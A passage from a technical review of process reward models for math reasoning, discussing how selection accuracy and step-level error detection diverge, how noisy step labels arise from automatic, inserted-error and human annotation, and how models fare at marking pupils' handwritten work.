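Chan and colleagues also sketch a proof that, with enough calibration data, BR2-PRM would choose as well as an oracle that knows which errors each solution contains. That can't be true in general. If a checker rates everything 3, its ratings carry no information about errors, so BR2-PRM can't tell the solutions apart however much calibration data it has.

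### When tolerance looks like skill

All these experiments score the chosen solution by its final answer. A checker can therefore get credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through false steps, and a stricter checker can lose credit for rejecting it.

Suppose a solver writes only two solutions to the parallel-lines problem. One relies on the false claim that AB is parallel to DE but still gets the correct answer, 32°. The other wrongly puts A and D on the same side of BC and gets 148°. A tolerant checker misses the false claim about DE and picks 32°. A stricter checker flags that claim but misses the error about A and D, so it picks 148°, even though it found an error that the tolerant checker missed.

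The stricter checker would lose nothing if the solver had also written a sound solution and the checker had scored it highest. The bias therefore matters most on hard problems, where right answers are rare and more of them come with wrong steps.

Zhang and colleagues support the objection with evidence from problems without pictures. They had the PRMs from their comparison of training labels choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks:

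| Training labels | Selection | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 860,000 solutions | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model's verdicts, same solutions | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, 264,000 solutions | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Automatic, Math-Shepherd, 440,000 solutions | 64.3 | 28.9 |

In the first three rows, selection gets worse as error detection gets better. But the differences in selection are at most one point, and the last row breaks the pattern because that PRM was worst at both. Simple voting scored 66.2, higher than any of the PRMs. These results show that PRMs can differ greatly in error detection and still select solutions about equally well, but they are weak evidence that better error detection makes selection worse.

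Zhang and colleagues also tested checkers on 521 ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. The PRM trained on human labels found the errors in 38.2% of these solutions on average, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd found them in 3.8%. Yet their selection scores differed by only 0.6 points.

With four other PRMs, the last step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, and a low score there strongly affects both the minimum and the product. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise PRMs for selection can end up with something closer to an outcome reward model.

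Zhang and colleagues' broader comparison is less one-sided. Across its eleven PRMs, ProcessBench and selection scores correlate at about 0.84, but the correlation falls to about 0.33 without the two final PRMs they developed, which did best on both measures. The clearest exception is a 72B outcome reward model, which scored 68.9 on selection, almost the same as the best PRM's 69.3, but 38.9 on ProcessBench, where that PRM scored 78.3.

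A checker may not even need to read the explanation in a solution to improve the answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, trained checkers to choose among five possible next steps while a solver worked on problems without pictures. One checker read the full text, and another read only the equations. The table shows the solver's accuracy with checkers built on DeepSeekMath-7B:

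| What the checker reads | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| Full text | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Equations from all steps so far | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| Latest equation only | 82.1 | 37.5 |

The words made almost no difference, but the earlier equations helped, so the checker was probably doing more than verifying one calculation at a time. However, if it saw only the equations in "AB is parallel to DE, so angle B equals angle C", it would see the correct equation without the false reason given for it. A checker can therefore improve the solver's answers without being able to detect a false reason given in words.

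### When the right answer is enough

Someone who only wants to know angle B may not care whether the checker chose 32° for a good reason. Selection accuracy measures what that person needs, and it avoids disputes about how to label steps that rely on an earlier mistake. For this use, a checker that chooses better answers is preferable even if it finds fewer errors.

Selection is harder to use as a general test because the result depends on the solver as well as the checker. It also takes a lot of computation, since the solver has to write many solutions to every problem. *VisualPRM* gives both as reasons for a separate benchmark of step verdicts. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, which makes sense for a checker with more than one use.

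Step verdicts matter more when developers choose training examples for a solver, because an answer key often lets them discard wrong answers without a checker. Wang and colleagues did so for 30,000 problems and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining solutions. Its MathVista accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.7%. When they instead kept only the solution that Athena-PRM scored highest for each problem, accuracy reached 69.8%.

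The answer key had already removed the wrong answers, so Athena-PRM must have helped in some other way, perhaps by choosing solutions with sounder steps. But the difference is only 11 questions out of 1,000, and part of it might come from training on one solution per problem instead of several.

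## How far can the step labels be trusted?

The tests count a checker as wrong whenever it disagrees with a step's label, so an incorrect label can make a good checker look worse than it is. Labels come from three main sources, and each produces its own kind of mistake.

| Source | What decides the label | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human marking | A person reads the step | The person overlooks an error, or has a different idea of what counts as one |
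| Inserted errors | A model spoils a correct solution and lists the wrong steps | The original already had an error, or the list is incomplete |
| Automatic estimates | A solver continues from the step and may or may not reach the right answer | The solver recovers from a wrong step, or fails after a correct one |

The tests of step judging described so far take their labels from human marking or inserted errors. Developers mostly use automatically estimated labels for training, where bad labels produce weaker checkers rather than unfair test scores.

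### Sixteen tries at the right answer

*VisualPRM* labels each step in its training data by having a solver write 16 continuations from that step. The step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

Suppose a step in the parallel-lines problem wrongly puts A and D on the same side of BC. Most continuations will keep the error and get 148°, but perhaps one in ten will correct it from the diagram and get the right answer, 32°. The chance that none of the 16 continuations reaches 32° is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so the false step has about an 81% chance of being labelled correct.

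Writing more continuations makes this worse. The chance is 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. More continuations give a better estimate of the success rate, but the rule depends only on whether the rate is above zero.

The obvious remedy is to require more successes. This table gives the chance that a step gets the label "correct" under three cut-offs:

| True success rate | At least 1 of 16 | At least 3 of 16 | At least 5 of 16 |
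|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 56% | 4% | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 21% | 2% |
| 25% | 99% | 80% | 37% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

A stricter cut-off would catch most false steps that have a 10% success rate. But a correct step in a hard problem can also have a 10% success rate, and the stricter cut-off would reject it just as often. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a success rate of 25%.

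The lenient rule worked best. VisualPRM's score on VisualProcessBench fell from 62.0 to 60.7 when its developers required three successes, and to 60.2 with five. Its accuracy at choosing solutions also fell, from 41.1 to 40.5 and then 40.0. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on problems without pictures, using eight continuations per step. Rejecting correct steps apparently harms training more than approving some wrong ones.

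One published example from VisualPRM's training data shows that a step's success rate can have little to do with its correctness. The question asks for the date in a letter, and the solution opens by saying it will follow some steps to find it. This opening contains nothing that could be wrong, but only one of its 16 continuations succeeded. If the true success rate is 1 in 16, the same procedure would label the opening "wrong" 36% of the time. The solution then finds the date 11/20 in the letter and gives it as the answer, but this step scored 0 out of 16. The answer key probably has the date in another form.

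### How automatic labels compare with other labels

Zhang and colleagues labelled the same solutions both automatically and with a language model, then kept only those for which the two methods put the first error in the same place, about 40% of the data. At least one method must have been wrong about most of the solutions they discarded. A PRM trained on the 40% they kept did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels.

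This disagreement is much larger than the roughly 17% error rate that Athena-PRM's developers found for individual steps. The two results are compatible because a solution with ten steps has ten chances for a disagreement.

Filtered labels can be better for training than human ones. Zhang and colleagues' final 7B PRM, trained on solutions where the two methods agreed, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while a PRM with the same base model scored 56.5 after training on the human labels of PRM800K. The amount and variety of data probably explain much of the difference, since the automatic method started from about 500,000 problems and the human labels cover only the MATH collection.

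Human labels can be cheap, although cost is the usual reason for using automatic ones. Labelling VisualProcessBench took 39 person-days at about $37 each, or roughly $1,440 in total and five cents per step. At that price, labelling the two million steps in the first version of VisualPRM's training data by hand would have cost about $107,000. The automatic method instead needed some 32 million continuations.

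### Errors made to order

*MPBench* and PRMBench-V use GPT-4o to insert errors into solutions, and label the steps based on where it inserts them. These labels are right only if the original solution was sound and GPT-4o made the mistake it was supposed to make. PRMBench-V also relies on GPT-4o to list the later steps that the mistake invalidates.

Models can have difficulty producing natural mistakes. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write the reasoning of a seventh-grade pupil who gets a particular wrong answer. In one problem, Julia has a package of plastic spoons, uses three, receives five more and ends up with 12. The pupil answers that the package held 4 spoons. Claude correctly solved x − 3 + 5 = 12 to get x = 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to get 4.

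Ikram and colleagues filter out solutions like this because they don't represent a real misunderstanding. GPT-4o had more freedom in PRMBench-V, where it could choose its own wrong result. But an error that a model deliberately adds to a correct solution can still stand out in ways that natural errors don't.

### When other models can finish the solution

Before inserting errors, Chan and colleagues keep a solution only if three models can give the right answer without seeing its last step. Like VisualPRM's labels, this check uses a right answer as evidence of correct steps, but it is much stricter. If each model independently had a 10% chance of recovering from an error, all three would recover only 0.1% of the time. With a 90% chance each, all three would recover 73% of the time. The check therefore works well unless the models can easily get the right answer despite a bad step.

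Strong models can often reach the correct answer even when they are given wrong reasoning. Ikram and colleagues gave models a simulated pupil's wrong reasoning, with the final answer removed, and told them to follow the pupil's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the correct answer in 70.4% of cases and the pupil's wrong answer in only 21.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer in 34.4% of cases, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b did so in about 20%.

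These were word problems without pictures, and Chan and colleagues used different models. But their prompt asked only for the final answer based on the previous reasoning, which does even less to make a model preserve a mistake. One of the three models, GPT-4o, also wrote the original solutions, so it may overlook its own errors.

Chan and colleagues' diagram of the procedure may show an error that this check missed. The diagram uses the parallel-lines problem, in which angle D of triangle CDE is 74°. One sentence in it says that angle B equals angle CDE, "which we've calculated as 32°", and another version of that sentence gives 42°. Both versions contradict the problem, because angle CDE is the angle at D. Angle C is the one that measures 32°. If the 32° version passed the check, as its correct final answer suggests, the three models approved a false step.

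The mistake is only in the name of the angle, and human reviewers later examined the solutions, so it may never have reached the benchmark. If a mistake like this did get through, it could appear without an error label in all nine flawed versions of the solution. A checker that flagged it would then get a strict accuracy of 0 on those versions, even if it also flagged every inserted error.

### Where is the first error?

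Human marking avoids these problems, but people often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues measured this in a pilot study for their physics test. Six annotators watched a training video, studied nine worked examples and then independently marked 18 solutions that models had written. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
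| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first wrong one, within one step? | 64.3% |
| Which step is the first wrong one, exactly? | 43.4% |

The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. If a solver tries an approach and abandons it, one annotator may see a mistake and another a reasonable attempt. For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an unsuitable approach is not an error, but making a false claim while trying it is.

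They also dropped a question about the type of error, because about three-quarters of the annotators' answers fell into just two categories. Other tests that divide errors into many kinds may have the same problem.

The clearer rules didn't remove the disagreement. In the main study, some solutions had labels both from physicists and from a debate between two AI models. The two labels agreed on whether the solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both labels marked a wrong step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author set the final label himself for 42 of the 237 solutions. These included 16 of the 24 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, so the results for that group depend heavily on his judgement.

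ProcessBench leaves out solutions its annotators couldn't agree on. *VisualPRM* gives no figure for agreement between annotators on VisualProcessBench. The VisualProcessBench annotators marked every step, so they didn't have to choose a single first error, but there were more verdicts they could disagree about.

### Why 94% and 43% are compatible

The published agreement rates are much higher for inserted errors, at 94% for PRMBench-V and more than 95% for MPBench. But those reviewers only had to judge an error that GPT-4o had already inserted, while Yeadon and colleagues' annotators had to search the whole solution without knowing whether it contained an error.

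Confirming a suspected mistake is much easier than finding one. Judging whether an inserted error is valid also involves only two possible verdicts, while the first error in a ten-step solution could be in any of the ten steps.

The reviewers of PRMBench-V also checked items that other people had already approved. If nearly all the items are valid, two reviewers will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Two people who each approve 97% of the items at random will agree on about 94% of them.

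Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Chan and colleagues chose not to use it because it can be misleadingly low when nearly every item is valid. Their objection is reasonable, since two reviewers may approve almost everything because the data are good. But then the useful figure is the share of items that both reviewers approved, and Chan and colleagues report only how often the reviewers agreed.

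In a fair comparison, people would look for the first wrong step in solutions whose inserted errors were not marked. Agreement might well be higher than 43%, because many inserted errors are obvious from their wording. Neither *MPBench* nor PRMBench-V reports such a test.

### How much could bad labels lower a score?

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any checker can score. Suppose 30% of the steps in a test are wrong and annotators mislabel 10% of all steps at random. A perfect checker would get a macro F1 of about 88.5 instead of 100 because its output wouldn't match the wrong labels.

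VRPRM's 69.2 on VisualProcessBench is far below that. For a perfect checker to score so low, annotators would have to mislabel about 28% of the steps. That seems too many for people who knew the right answer, so the checker's mistakes probably explain most of the gap. But a difference of a few points between two checkers could just reflect how closely each follows the annotators' conventions.

### Marking pupils' exam answers

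Most of the labels discussed so far are for solutions that models wrote. Teachers would want to use checkers on students' work, where the mistakes may be different. In June 2026, Mao, Xu and colleagues tested this in *RealMath-Eval* with 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometric functions and conic sections.

For comparison, models of varying ability wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems while imitating pupils. Experts marked both sets in the same way. Four models then received each problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the text of an answer, and had to give it a mark. The table shows how often they gave exactly the expert's mark and how often they were off by at least two points:

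| Marker | Exact mark, model-written | Exact mark, pupils | Off by 2+, model-written | Off by 2+, pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four did worse on the pupils' answers. Gemini's mean squared error rose from 1.24 to 2.96. Vague marking rules can't explain this, because a second person who re-marked 50 of the pupils' answers gave 82% of them the same mark and was never off by two points. People evidently agree much more when they have a marking scheme that lists what each part of a solution is worth than when they have to locate the first error.

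Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini's score was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, the main problem was how many points to deduct for an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Tests of step judging show a similar bias towards approval.

The pupils' mistakes were also more varied than the models'. Mao and colleagues converted the wrong passages into numerical representations of their meaning, and the representations of the models' passages formed tighter groups. The pupils' next steps were also harder for a small language model to predict. Checkers may therefore be better at recognising models' typical mistakes than pupils' mistakes.

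Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main reason for Gemini's marking errors. Mao and colleagues had 72 badly marked answers rewritten in a standard format with the same reasoning, and Gemini's marks were still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them.

The gap could have other explanations, however. Models of varying ability may not produce the same spread of marks as pupils, and completely correct solutions are probably easier to mark than half-right ones. Software also transcribed the pupils' handwriting, and some mistakes may remain even though Mao and colleagues corrected the text and removed unreliable transcriptions. The experiment used only 14 problems, so the size of the gap could be quite different on another exam. It also tested marks for whole solutions, so it is only indirect evidence about step verdicts.

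### Reading what a pupil actually drew

The markers in *RealMath-Eval* read text, so they don't have to interpret drawings. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well eleven multimodal models from 2025 could do this, using 2,030 images of handwritten work by school pupils in the United States. Teachers had described the images and answered questions about them. The models answered the same kinds of questions, such as how many dots a pupil drew or what errors the pupil made.

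Every model was worse at describing work that contained an error. When Lucy and colleagues compared correct and incorrect work on the same problems, the difference in accuracy ranged from 5.9 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10.1 for Llama 4 Scout. The models only had to answer questions about what was on the page, not judge whether it was right.

Messy handwriting explained only part of the gap. One of the researchers neatly redrew 336 of the images, half showing correct work and half incorrect. The gap shrank from 10.0 points to 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.5 to 4.3 for GPT-5, but grew from 8.9 to 9.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

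Part of the reason may be that models are biased towards seeing a correct solution. In one example, most pupils solved a problem by drawing an array of 12 dots. Another pupil drew no array, but the model described 12 dots in this pupil's work too. Lucy and colleagues looked at four models' wrong descriptions of incorrect work and found that between 29% and 35% of these descriptions matched what pupils with correct solutions had done. A checker that makes this mistake could approve a solution that the pupil never wrote.

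The models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct. When these were yes-or-no questions, some models were barely better than chance. Some tended to report errors that weren't there, while others tended to overlook real ones. A teacher's written description of the image helped, but even with it the models did worse on these questions than they did on other questions about the same images without it. Reading the handwriting was therefore only part of their difficulty.
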